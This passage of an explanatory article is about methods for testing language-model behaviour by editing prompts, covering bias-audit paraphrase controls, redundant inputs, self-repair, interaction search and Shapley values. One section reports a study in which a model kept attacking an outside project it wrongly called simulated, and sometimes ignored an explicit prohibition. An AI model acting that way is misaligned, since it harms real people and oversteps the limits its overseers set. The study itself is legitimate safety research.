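Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with repeated samples from the unedited prompt, the usual check for sampling noise. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase on any of the five measures. An edit can therefore have a real effect on the output that is no larger than the effect of rewording. The figure of 12 is partly due to the paraphrase comparison, which used different statistics and was more demanding. They did not try to work out how much of the drop from 14 to 2 came from each difference between the tests.

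The choice of reference edit also affected the results for style. On the question about managing at home, colourful language on the smaller model produced 26 percentage points more flips than a fixed added sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", but only 17 points more than the matched paraphrase. Colourful edits often changed more than half of the tokens, far more than one added sentence does. GPT-5.2 had difficulty writing paraphrases that changed as much. Half came very close to the target, but those that missed it changed too little, so even the 17 points may be slightly too high.

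A test that finds so little might be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, compared with 3% and 0% for the paraphrases. They also asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level.

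These checks show that the method can detect an enormous effect and usually reports no effect when there is none. Bias audits look for effects between those extremes, where the choice of measure matters a great deal. In simulations, Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected effects of moderate size, while the flip rate mostly missed them. The flip rate does worst when nearly all the answers are the same. The smaller Llama model answered "yes" to the question about resources for 99 of the 100 patients, so a small shift was very unlikely to show up as a flip.

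### What it means to fail the comparison

Paraphrases can change the meaning as well as the wording. In medical notes, a small rewording can make a symptom sound worse or a patient seem less reliable, and a good model ought to respond to that. The reference edit then changes the output more than wording alone would, so the factor needs a larger effect to stand out. This makes the test conservative, and a factor that fails it may still have an effect.

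Small samples create the same uncertainty. For the smaller model on MedQA, the gap of 0.8 points had a p-value of 0.27, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to 3 points. Swapping the patient's sex may flip no more answers than a paraphrase does, or it may flip about 3 more per 100.

To show that an effect is absent or small, a researcher has to say in advance how large an effect would matter and then rule out anything larger. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) did this with 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed each patient's race and sex, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. They could also rule out any difference larger than one point on a ten-point scale of pain severity. In an earlier part of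 the study, with four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended opioids, and for those decisions they claim only that they detected no difference.

A large effect of paraphrasing does not cancel a directional effect of the factor. Q-Pain is a set of medical cases for testing whether a model denies pain treatment to some groups more than others. Yang and colleagues used it to test GPT-2 Large, an old model. They compared eight groups defined by race and sex, which gives 28 pairs, and found significant differences in 5 of them. In three of those five, the model was more likely to deny treatment to an Asian man than to the other patient. For four of the five, a paraphrase also changed the probability of denial significantly, which they argue casts doubt on attributing the differences to race.

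That argument is weak, because a paraphrase that raises the probability of denial for everyone doesn't explain why the same wording produces more denials for Asian men than for Hispanic men. Another of their results gives a stronger reason for doubt. Adding the irrelevant sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." significantly shifted the average probability of denial for all eight groups. If one irrelevant sentence can do that, the word "Asian" or a particular patient's name might also shift the average for reasons unrelated to race. Using other words or names to indicate the same race can rule this out, but paraphrasing the surrounding text can't, because it leaves the original word and name in place.

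They also ran the signed regression on Q-Pain, comparing Asian with White patients and Black with White patients on GPT-2 Large and two modern models. The only significant result in the suspected direction was for Asian patients on GPT-2 Large. The shift was −0.087 log-odds when the reference was the added sentence and −0.004 when it was a paraphrase, so the result depended on the choice of reference. All the changes in Q-Pain go from White to another group, so any shift that the reference edit itself causes stays in the estimate. In Bias in Bios, that shift cancels out because half of the swaps go each way.

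DiscrimEval presents a model with 70 decisions about people. Yang and colleagues used it to compare a white 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that differed in sex, race or age, and none of the 14 moved the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did. Yet on the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which nearly triples the odds. They used five measures to compare the size or frequency of the changes, but did not test whether the average moved towards "yes". If the paraphrases moved individual answers just as far but in both directions, the profile could still have had a consistent effect.

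### Edits that carry other information

A paraphrase doesn't help when an edit also gives the model other information that could affect its answer. Names are the best-studied case. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with names such as Emily and Lakisha, and applicants with names that sounded Black received fewer calls. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. But a name also suggests class and culture, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. If Lakisha's résumé does worse than Emily's by more than any paraphrase could explain, the cause could still be race, class or both.

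People infer social class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 full names. Respondents thought people with typically Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with typically White or Asian names, and ranked people with Hispanic names lower still.

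These impressions can affect behaviour. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, wrote to US state legislators under different names and found that reply rates varied with the class a name suggested, even among names of the same race. The evidence is mixed, since some earlier studies that Crabtree and colleagues cite found no sign that people in such experiments respond to class.

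The "information equivalence" in Landgrave and Weller's title comes from Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if the reader believes the same things about everything except the factor under study. If $Z$ is the version a reader sees and $B$ is what the reader believes about the rest of the scenario, the condition is

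$$B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)$$

Dafoe and colleagues had 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Researchers had used similar scenarios to find out whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Dafoe's team also asked what ten other features of the country had been like ten years earlier, such as its region, main religion and trade with the United States. The scenario gave no information about these, but the two groups' answers differed significantly on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian ally of the United States, so a difference in their support for war could have come from any of those beliefs.

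The readers' conclusions were reasonable, because democracies tend to differ from other countries in these ways. A language model learns from text that contains the same patterns, so the same problem is likely to arise. When Morla and colleagues checked their names, they found that the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, and that perceived class varied with race.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used language models to simulate shoppers and estimate demand for 40 products. They found that changing the treatment also changed details that the prompt left unstated and that should have stayed the same, and some of the results were implausible. For example, a simulated shopper who sees a higher price might assume that other shops have raised their prices too, and so be more willing to pay it than a real shopper.

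### Separating the factor from what comes with it

The most direct remedy is to express the factor in several ways. Young and Matthews used two names for each group to distinguish a quirk of one name from an effect of the group. But different names may share the same problem, so Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared different kinds of cue in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, legal and salary advice, and indicated the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label.

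For each prompt, the study measured how far each cue moved the answer from the no-cue answer, then checked whether different cues moved the same prompts in the same way. The effects of different lists of Black names correlated at about 0.99. The effects of names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, and those of dialect and the other cues at only 0.49. An auditor who tried hundreds of names would have found very consistent results and might have credited them to race, even though another kind of cue would have given different results.

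The direction of the bias could change too. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the model favoured Black users under at least one cue and White users under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A single cue gave a different direction from the majority in almost a third of cases.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99% of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 9% to 36% of prompts with a name, depending on the list of names. If a name has no effect, the model may not have connected it with race. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of the other two models. It was apparently responding to the form of the language, and the same test on the other cues would not have shown this. Tonneau and colleagues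 recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, because an average would hide the differences between cues.

The experimenter can also choose wordings that separate the factor from what usually comes with it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of gender bias in Chile, used ten women's and ten men's names that suggest no particular class, such as Carolina and Rodrigo. It also paired each gender with names that suggest a high or low class, so that either gender or class could vary while the other stayed the same.

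Another remedy is to state the correlated attribute. If both applications say that the applicant has a degree from the same university, the model should be less likely to infer education from the name. This helps only partly with people. In Crabtree and colleagues' survey, respondents who knew a person's level of education still placed people with Black names in a lower social class, although the gap was much smaller for people with an Ivy League degree.

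Dafoe and colleagues tried the same remedy in a study of welfare applicants named Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of how good a worker the applicant was brought readers' beliefs about the two women closer together on most points, including work experience. But readers' beliefs about the two still differed on whether she had grown up poor and whether she was likely to have another child soon.

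Adding detail to a scenario can also make the problem worse. If the scenario specifies that the country is in the Middle East, a reader who learns whether it is a democracy will draw an even stronger conclusion about its religion, because democracy and religion are more closely related there. Each added detail also makes it more likely that the combination doesn't exist. Gui and Toubia found that when a language model simulates a decision, stating an attribute can make it artificially important. A real shopper may never think about a competitor's price, but the model is likely to take it into account if the prompt mentions it.

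The prompt can instead explain why the factor has the value it does. In another version of the nuclear scenario, an assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives, and the country stays democratic, or dies, and the army takes over. Since the outcome depends on where the bullet hit, readers have little reason to imagine that the two countries differ in other ways. This version did the most to reduce differences in what readers believed about the two countries' other traits, but the result applies only to countries where one death could end democracy.

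Gui and Toubia took a similar approach and told the model about the design of the experiment, which improved the simulations for every model they tested. The approach suits factors that someone could plausibly assign at random, such as a price. Race is harder because it is difficult to imagine any event that would assign it at random and leave the rest of a person's life the same.

When none of this is possible, the experimenter can make a weaker claim, such as "changing Emily to Latoya lowered the score," which assumes nothing about what the names signal. Morla and colleagues do this, describing any disparity they find as a response to everything a name signals. That is enough for some purposes, since an applicant called Latoya loses the job whether the model was responding to her race or to her apparent class. But the distinction matters for predicting how the model will treat a Black applicant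 called Emily.

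## What does it mean when the output does not change?

Suppose an experimenter deletes a sentence from a prompt and a deterministic model gives the same answer. This proves that the answer did not need the sentence, given the rest of the prompt, but the model may still have used it. The same information may appear elsewhere in the prompt, or the model may rely on another input once the sentence is removed. The sentence may have two effects that cancel, or an effect too small to change the answer. If the model samples its output, the experimenter may also have collected too few responses to detect a real difference.

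### When the prompt states a fact twice

Add a fifth sentence to the parcel prompt: *The courier collected the parcel in Rotterdam on Monday.* The model can now get the day of departure from either of two sentences. With invented numbers, the deletions might give:

| Deleted | Probability of "Thursday" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | |
| The parcel left Rotterdam on Monday. | 0.80 | 0 |
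| The courier collected the parcel in Rotterdam on Monday. | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both sentences | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, although the model needs the day of departure as much as it ever did.

When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, philosophers call the effect overdetermined. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. The philosopher David Lewis defined an event as depending on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. By this definition, the shattering depends on neither throw, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

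Mueller writes about the inside of neural networks, where researchers switch off single neurons and can't see in advance which neurons do the same job. The same logic applies to inputs, but the evidence differs. As of 2024, nobody had shown strict overdetermination among the parts of a large language model. When several parts promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Strict overdetermination is easy to find in prompts, because people often give the same information more than once.

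In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in two sets of questions about long documents. In one set, 19.5% of the test questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. In the other, which covered financial reports, the figure was 54%, though this was based on only 26 questions. They covered the marked passage and asked four models the questions again. When the fact also appeared elsewhere, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% did. So for roughly half of these answers, covering only the marked passage would have missed a dependence on the fact.

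For comparison, when the covered fact appeared only once, between 11% and 33% of answers stayed the same. This shows that covering a passage normally does remove the information.

Some answers stayed the same even when every known copy of the fact was covered. The models may have guessed, used a copy that nobody had found, or remembered the fact from training. Deleting text from the input doesn't remove what a model remembers. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can show where a model got a claim. Leave-one-out, which deletes one input at a time, scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a fact can reveal more than deleting it. If every copy in the document is changed from 92 to 40 and the model answers "40", it can't have got the number from memory.

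Leave-one-out tends to underrate the figures that writers consider most important, because writers tend to repeat those figures in summaries, captions and conclusions. Mueller makes a similar point about networks: if a network stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removing one part at a time will miss those kinds more often.

Even a sentence that appears once contains some redundancy. If "left" is deleted from "The parcel left Rotterdam on Monday", most readers can still work out what happened. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced and misspelled words in prompts for five language models. The models often still answered correctly, although accuracy fell as the damage increased. Garg and Beck also trained small networks only on undamaged number sequences, and these networks could continue a sequence with some of its numbers missing.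 A test that deletes one word at a time will therefore find many words whose removal does not change the output, even when the sentence containing them has a large effect on it.

### When another input takes over

Some prompts include a fallback rule, such as this one: *Send the parcel to the address in the customer database. If there is none, use the address on the order form. Database: 12 Mill Lane. Order form: 12 Mill Lane. Where should the parcel go?* If the experimenter deletes the database address, the model uses the one on the order form and gives the same answer. The answer also stays the same if the experimenter deletes the order form's address instead.

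Here the database address determines the answer, and the order form is a backup. Philosophers call this preemption. In Mueller's version, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed.

Deleting inputs can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because in both cases the answer stays the same when either input is deleted and fails when both are. Changing an input's value can sometimes distinguish them. If the model uses the address in the database and relies on the order form only as a backup, changing the database address from "12 Mill Lane" to "5 Church Road" should change the answer, but making the same change only on the order form should not. This test shows which address the model uses when the two differ, but not necessarily which it used when they matched, because a conflict may lead the model to process both more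 carefully.

### When two effects cancel

Suppose a model rates job applicants out of ten, and one application includes the sentence *She has worked for six companies in eight years.* The sentence raises the rating by one point because it suggests broad experience, and lowers it by one point because it suggests she will soon leave. These effects cancel, so the rating is 7 with or without the sentence. Deleting other sentences too may not reveal either effect, since both come from the same one. The experimenter could instead ask the model for separate ratings of experience and loyalty, or tell it to ignore how long the applicant is likely to stay.

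Cancellation also explains why dependence may not carry through a chain of causes. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the boulder caused both the danger and the ducking that averted it. Without the boulder, the hiker would also have survived.

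Deleting part of a prompt can leave the answer unchanged even when the model's reasoning depended on that part. Suppose the prompt is *17 boxes of 6 eggs make 112 eggs. How many eggs are in 17 boxes?* The model notices the error, writes a correction in its reasoning and answers "102". If the experimenter deleted the correction, the answer might become "112", so the answer depends on the correction, which depends on the false total. Yet if the experimenter deletes the false total from the prompt, the answer is still "102".

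A researcher who has shown that an input changes the reasoning, and that the reasoning changes the answer, therefore has to test whether the input changes the answer. Mueller gives conditions, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, under which the first two effects do imply the third. If $A$ can produce every possible value of $B$, and every path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$, then $C$ depends on $A$ whenever it depends on $B$. The egg example fails the condition about paths because the false sum can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning, since the model has access to the prompt while it writes the answer. Mueller expects most chains of neurons to fail it too, because a network has so many routes around any one neuron.

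### When the effect is too small to see

Suppose a model outputs "yes" or "no" to whether a customer's email should go to a manager. The email contains three complaints, each of which adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes". Without any complaints the log-odds are −1.5, so with all three they are 1.5, a probability of 82%. Deleting one complaint lowers the probability to 62%, and a model that picks the more probable answer still outputs "yes". Deleting two lowers it to 38%, and the output changes to "no".

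Deleting any single complaint leaves the answer unchanged, but the log-odds show the effect of each one. They also help distinguish a threshold from redundancy, because deleting one of two interchangeable sentences barely changes even the log-odds. Researchers can hide effects again by applying their own cut-off. Mueller points out that studies of networks often measure continuous effects but then keep only the parts whose effect exceeds some arbitrary size.

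Too few samples can hide an effect. Suppose adding the sentence *The user is a nurse* lowers a model's rate of refusing medical questions from 20% to 10%. With 30 responses to each prompt, a standard test would miss the difference about four times in five. A null result from sampled responses should come with a confidence interval.

### Removing parts of the network instead

Researchers who switch off parts of a network also tend to see smaller effects than they expect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between positions in the text), another layer's effect increased to compensate. This happened even though the model, Chinchilla 7B, was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. An earlier study had suggested that dropout causes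 this compensation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much a model compensates when one of its parts is removed. Suppose one attention head, a unit within an attention layer, directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, an old model, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces Mary's lead over John by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Removing eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

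Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part while the main parts are working. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and looks for heads whose effect grows. Given one of the known backups and one other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

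Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is closer to cancellation than to preemption, in which backup heads take over when the main heads fail. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and another unit responds to that neuron by subtracting 1. Removing the neuron loses the 3 but also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. The smaller drop looks like the work of a backup, even though no other unit has started adding to the score.

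To test whether a backup component switches on or an already active component was opposing the neuron, researchers changed the strength of the neuron's signal gradually instead of removing it. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while an opponent should ease off in proportion. In four models that were judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 units they could test responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those 68 were opponents. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven were opponents. Lines fitted to the responses also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that were not used in the fit. This is good evidence that opposition explains part of why the output can stay the same, but it comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer.

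Both mechanisms may be at work. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten heads one after another from the model Pythia-410M, backup heads contributed more and suppression from other heads faded. Not every circuit seems to have a backup, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the parts that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searching again with the same method. The search found no compact replacement, although it could have missed a more spread-out one.

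The same method can be applied to prompts, by removing the input already known to matter and then testing the others again. But these results don't show that a network compensates in the same way for a deleted sentence, since deleting text leaves every head intact and gives the network a different but ordinary input.

### Removing inputs in groups

The solution to redundancy is to remove inputs in groups, which takes little work when the experimenter can recognise the copies. In the study of long documents, Yuan and colleagues used software to find copies of each fact, then covered them. Far more answers had survived when they covered a single passage than when they covered every copy marked in their own annotations, and covering the copies the software found closed 78% of that gap. A cruder rule covered every place where the key words or numbers appeared. It removed at least as many answers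 but hid three times as much of the document, so an answer lost that way may have depended on something else in the hidden text.

An experimenter who doesn't know which inputs belong together has to search the possible groups. Thirty sentences form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Counting the empty group, $n$ inputs form $2^n$ groups of all sizes, which is over a billion for thirty sentences.

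Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found a way to search far larger numbers of groups, provided that only a few of them matter. They describe each edited prompt by a list $m$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every input that stays and a zero for every input that a mask replaces. They then write the output measure as a sum over groups:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{m \cdot k} F(k)$$

Each $k$ is a group, and $m \cdot k$ is the number of its members still in the prompt. The coefficient $F(k)$ is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. The number of coefficients equals the number of possible prompts, so the formula can represent any pattern of outputs exactly.

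The four probabilities in the table give four coefficients for the two sentences about Monday. The empty group's coefficient is 0.64, the average of the four probabilities, and the coefficients for each sentence and for the pair are all −0.16. If the effects of the two sentences added up, the pair's coefficient would be zero. Each sentence has a nonzero coefficient, even though leave-one-out showed no effect, because the coefficient averages over prompts with and without the other sentence.

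SPEX relies on two regularities. Most coefficients are close to zero, and the large ones usually belong to small groups. It then finds the large ones as follows:

1. It runs the model on a designed set of masked prompts. A calculation on the results sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
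2. It repeats the runs with certain inputs switched, so that masked inputs return and the others disappear. A bin's total changes sign if its important group contains an odd number of the switched inputs. Each repeat therefore answers one yes-or-no question about which inputs are in the group.
3. It reads the group's members from the pattern of signs. The choice of switches follows an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover a message from a noisy channel, so a few wrong signs need not spoil the result.
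4. It uses three different sortings into bins. Once it has identified a group in one of them, it can account for that group in the others, which may leave another bin with a single large coefficient. It repeats this until it finds no more.

SPEX takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, which can form about $10^{30}$ groups, and it works for inputs of around 1,000 parts. Kang and colleagues tested the coefficients by using them to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of each prompt. On long inputs, the predictions were up to about 20% better than those from methods that give each input a single score. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, SPEX's top group of three sentences matched the three that human annotators had marked as necessary.

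*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where replacing one word at a time did not reveal what caused a model's errors. GPT-4o mini was given a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answered correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method of scoring single words attributed the errors to "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX, which looks for interactions between words, identified a group made up of both instances of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared. The model's answers had apparently depended on several cues that matched the familiar problem. Replacing four other words with synonyms would help show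 whether the improvement depended on these particular words.

Twenty thousand runs of a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity: when a group of inputs matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from an important group left a group that was also among the most important more than 80% of the time.

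ProxySPEX masks inputs at random, runs the model on what remains, and trains a substitute that needs less compute to predict the model's outputs. The substitute is a set of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree finds a group by splitting on one input and then on another, which is easiest when the smaller groups within it also have an effect. The program then calculates the coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks. ProxySPEX's predictions were roughly 15% to 25% better than those of a regression with one score per input.

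Both methods can fail when their assumptions are false. The trees did badly on artificial functions in which groups of five inputs mattered and smaller groups did not. Heavy repetition is also a problem, although it fits the pattern of groups within groups. If removing both of two interchangeable sentences lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.16, three coefficients of size 0.16 describe the effect. With five such sentences, the same drop is spread over 31 coefficients of size 0.02, which noise can easily hide. Random masking also removes all five copies in only one prompt out of 32. Searching the prompt also cannot find a copy stored in the model's memory.

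### Checking that the experiment could have found an effect

A null result is more informative if the experiment includes a *positive control*, a comparison that should change the output if the experiment is working. Yang and colleagues included one by asking the models "Is this patient male?" The answers showed that the models had taken in the swapped words.

The UK AI Security Institute's study of Mythos 5 included such a control in its main experiment. While attacking an outside software project, the model had described the people running it as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary of the model's earlier work from just before a key step in the attack, removed the misleading descriptions, and added up to 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model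 was on the real internet. Starting from the same edited summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it questions about the target.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the limits of the test. With all 16 edits, it still prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. If its answers had also stayed the same, it might have missed the new information. The changed answers rule that out, because they show that the model had read the edits and could draw the right conclusion from them.

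The behaviour did change in another condition, where the researchers added a section repeating that the targets were real and outside the test, and telling the model not to attack them. The model still attacked them in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying given the explicit prohibition but far below 25 out of 25. The summary could therefore affect what the model did, but the 16 edits were not enough to change the behaviour.

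An unchanged attack rate of 100% doesn't rule out a weaker inclination to attack, just as an unchanged "yes" doesn't rule out a fall in its probability. With 25 runs, the true attack rate after 16 edits could also be as low as about 86%.

The control shows what the model could conclude when asked, which may differ from what it considered while working, because a direct question draws attention to the target. When the researchers repeated a question after every turn of the runs with 16 edits, the model's answers described the person as simulated more and more often, although most runs had produced evidence against any link between that person and the test. The model may have acted on a conclusion it had not yet reached when the runs began.

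For some models, the gap between answers and behaviour depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the target was real, just three of them, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, accepting poor arguments that allowed it to finish its task. For example, it took signs that the project used AI coding tools as evidence that its maintainer was an AI. The researchers lacked the details of its training needed to test where this tendency came from. Software made up the responses to everything the model did, and in 9% of these runs the model considered whether those responses were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines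 their main findings, but the experiment covers one kind of task and can't establish how often the model would ignore the same information outside a simulation.

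## Why can removing an input and adding it give different answers?

In the parcel prompt that mentions Monday twice, deleting either mention changes nothing, but adding one to a prompt with neither raises the probability of "Thursday" from 0.16 to 0.80.

A factor is *necessary at a background* if removing it from that background removes the output, and *sufficient at a background* if adding it to that background produces the output. At any one background, both tests compare the same two prompts, one with the factor and one without, so they must agree. They can disagree in practice because experimenters usually remove a factor from the full prompt but add it to an empty one, so the two tests use different backgrounds.

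### Telling AND from OR

Let $A$ and $B$ be two inputs that equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let $f(A, B)$ be 1 if the model gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise. If $f$ is AND, the model gives that answer only when both inputs are present. If $f$ is OR, either input is enough.

| Test | Output under AND | Output under OR |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $A$ from the full input | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
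| Remove $B$ from the full input | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Add $A$ to the empty input | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Add $B$ to the empty input | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

The two sentences about Monday behave like OR, while the day of departure and the delivery time behave almost like AND. In the original parcel prompt, deleting the Monday sentence lowers the model's output by 0.64, but adding it when the delivery time is also missing raises the output by only 0.06.

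For two inputs, the result of removing $A$ minus the result of adding it is

$$[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

This is the interaction between $A$ and $B$. It is 1 under AND, −1 under OR, and 0 if the two effects simply add up, in which case removal and addition give the same answer.

With more inputs, both tests can miss an input that matters. In the email with three complaints, the model needs two of them to answer "yes". Removing one complaint from the full email doesn't change the answer, and neither does adding one to an email without complaints. Each complaint matters only when exactly one of the others is present, and neither test covers that case.

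### Why the Shapley value can't tell them apart

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, list both removal from the full input and addition to the empty one among the scores that researchers use. They also give the formula for the Shapley value, which averages over the backgrounds in between. If $D$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

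$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ and the rest come after it. The formula therefore averages the change from adding $i$ over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

With two inputs there are two orders, and the Shapley value is the average of the addition result and the removal result:

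$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)]$$

Under AND, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Under OR, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The same calculation gives $B$ one half in both cases.

AND and OR give each input the same Shapley value, however many inputs there are. When $d$ inputs are added one at a time, the output appears with the last input under AND and with the first under OR. Each input comes last in $1/d$ of the possible orders and first in $1/d$ of them, so its value is $1/d$ in both cases. In the parcel prompts, the Monday sentence has a Shapley value of 0.35 when it is the only source for the day and shares credit with the delivery time, and 0.32 when it shares credit with a second copy of itself. Yet deleting the sentence ruins the answer in the first prompt and has no effect in the second.

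### Noising and denoising

Researchers face the same choice when they use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In noising, a researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites some activations with those from the Louvre prompt. If the answer "Rome" disappears, the overwritten activations were necessary. In denoising, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt and pastes in activations from the Colosseum prompt. If "Rome" appears, the pasted activations were sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other, because noising finds both inputs to an AND and neither input to an OR, while denoising does the opposite.

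Denoising inside a network can also make a late component look sufficient by itself when it depends on earlier ones. In an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary, but denoising them one at a time restores "Prize" only for the neuron. This happens because the network computed the neuron's pasted value from both words and the head's output in the other run. Words in a prompt don't have this problem, since the model doesn't compute one prompt word from another.

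In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both noising and denoising to classify the connections in a network. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR, and one that both detect has an additive effect. The researchers checked the classification on GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary, John and the store, by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

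The classification depends on each method's cut-off. If noising keeps far more connections than denoising, some additive connections end up in the AND group. Chen, Yang and colleagues limit this by keeping the two lists about equally long. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't guarantee that each connection is classified correctly.

They also explain why searches that rely on noising can give different results from run to run. Suppose a program removes one input at a time and restores it only if the output changes. Under OR, the program discards whichever input it tries first. The other input is now necessary, so the program keeps it and reports it as important. The same happens when a search trims a prompt sentence by sentence and the prompt contains two copies of a fact. Which copy remains depends on the search order.

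### Scoring an explanation by removal

Many methods rank the words of an input by importance, and researchers often evaluate these rankings with two scores, *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, calculate both from the same average:

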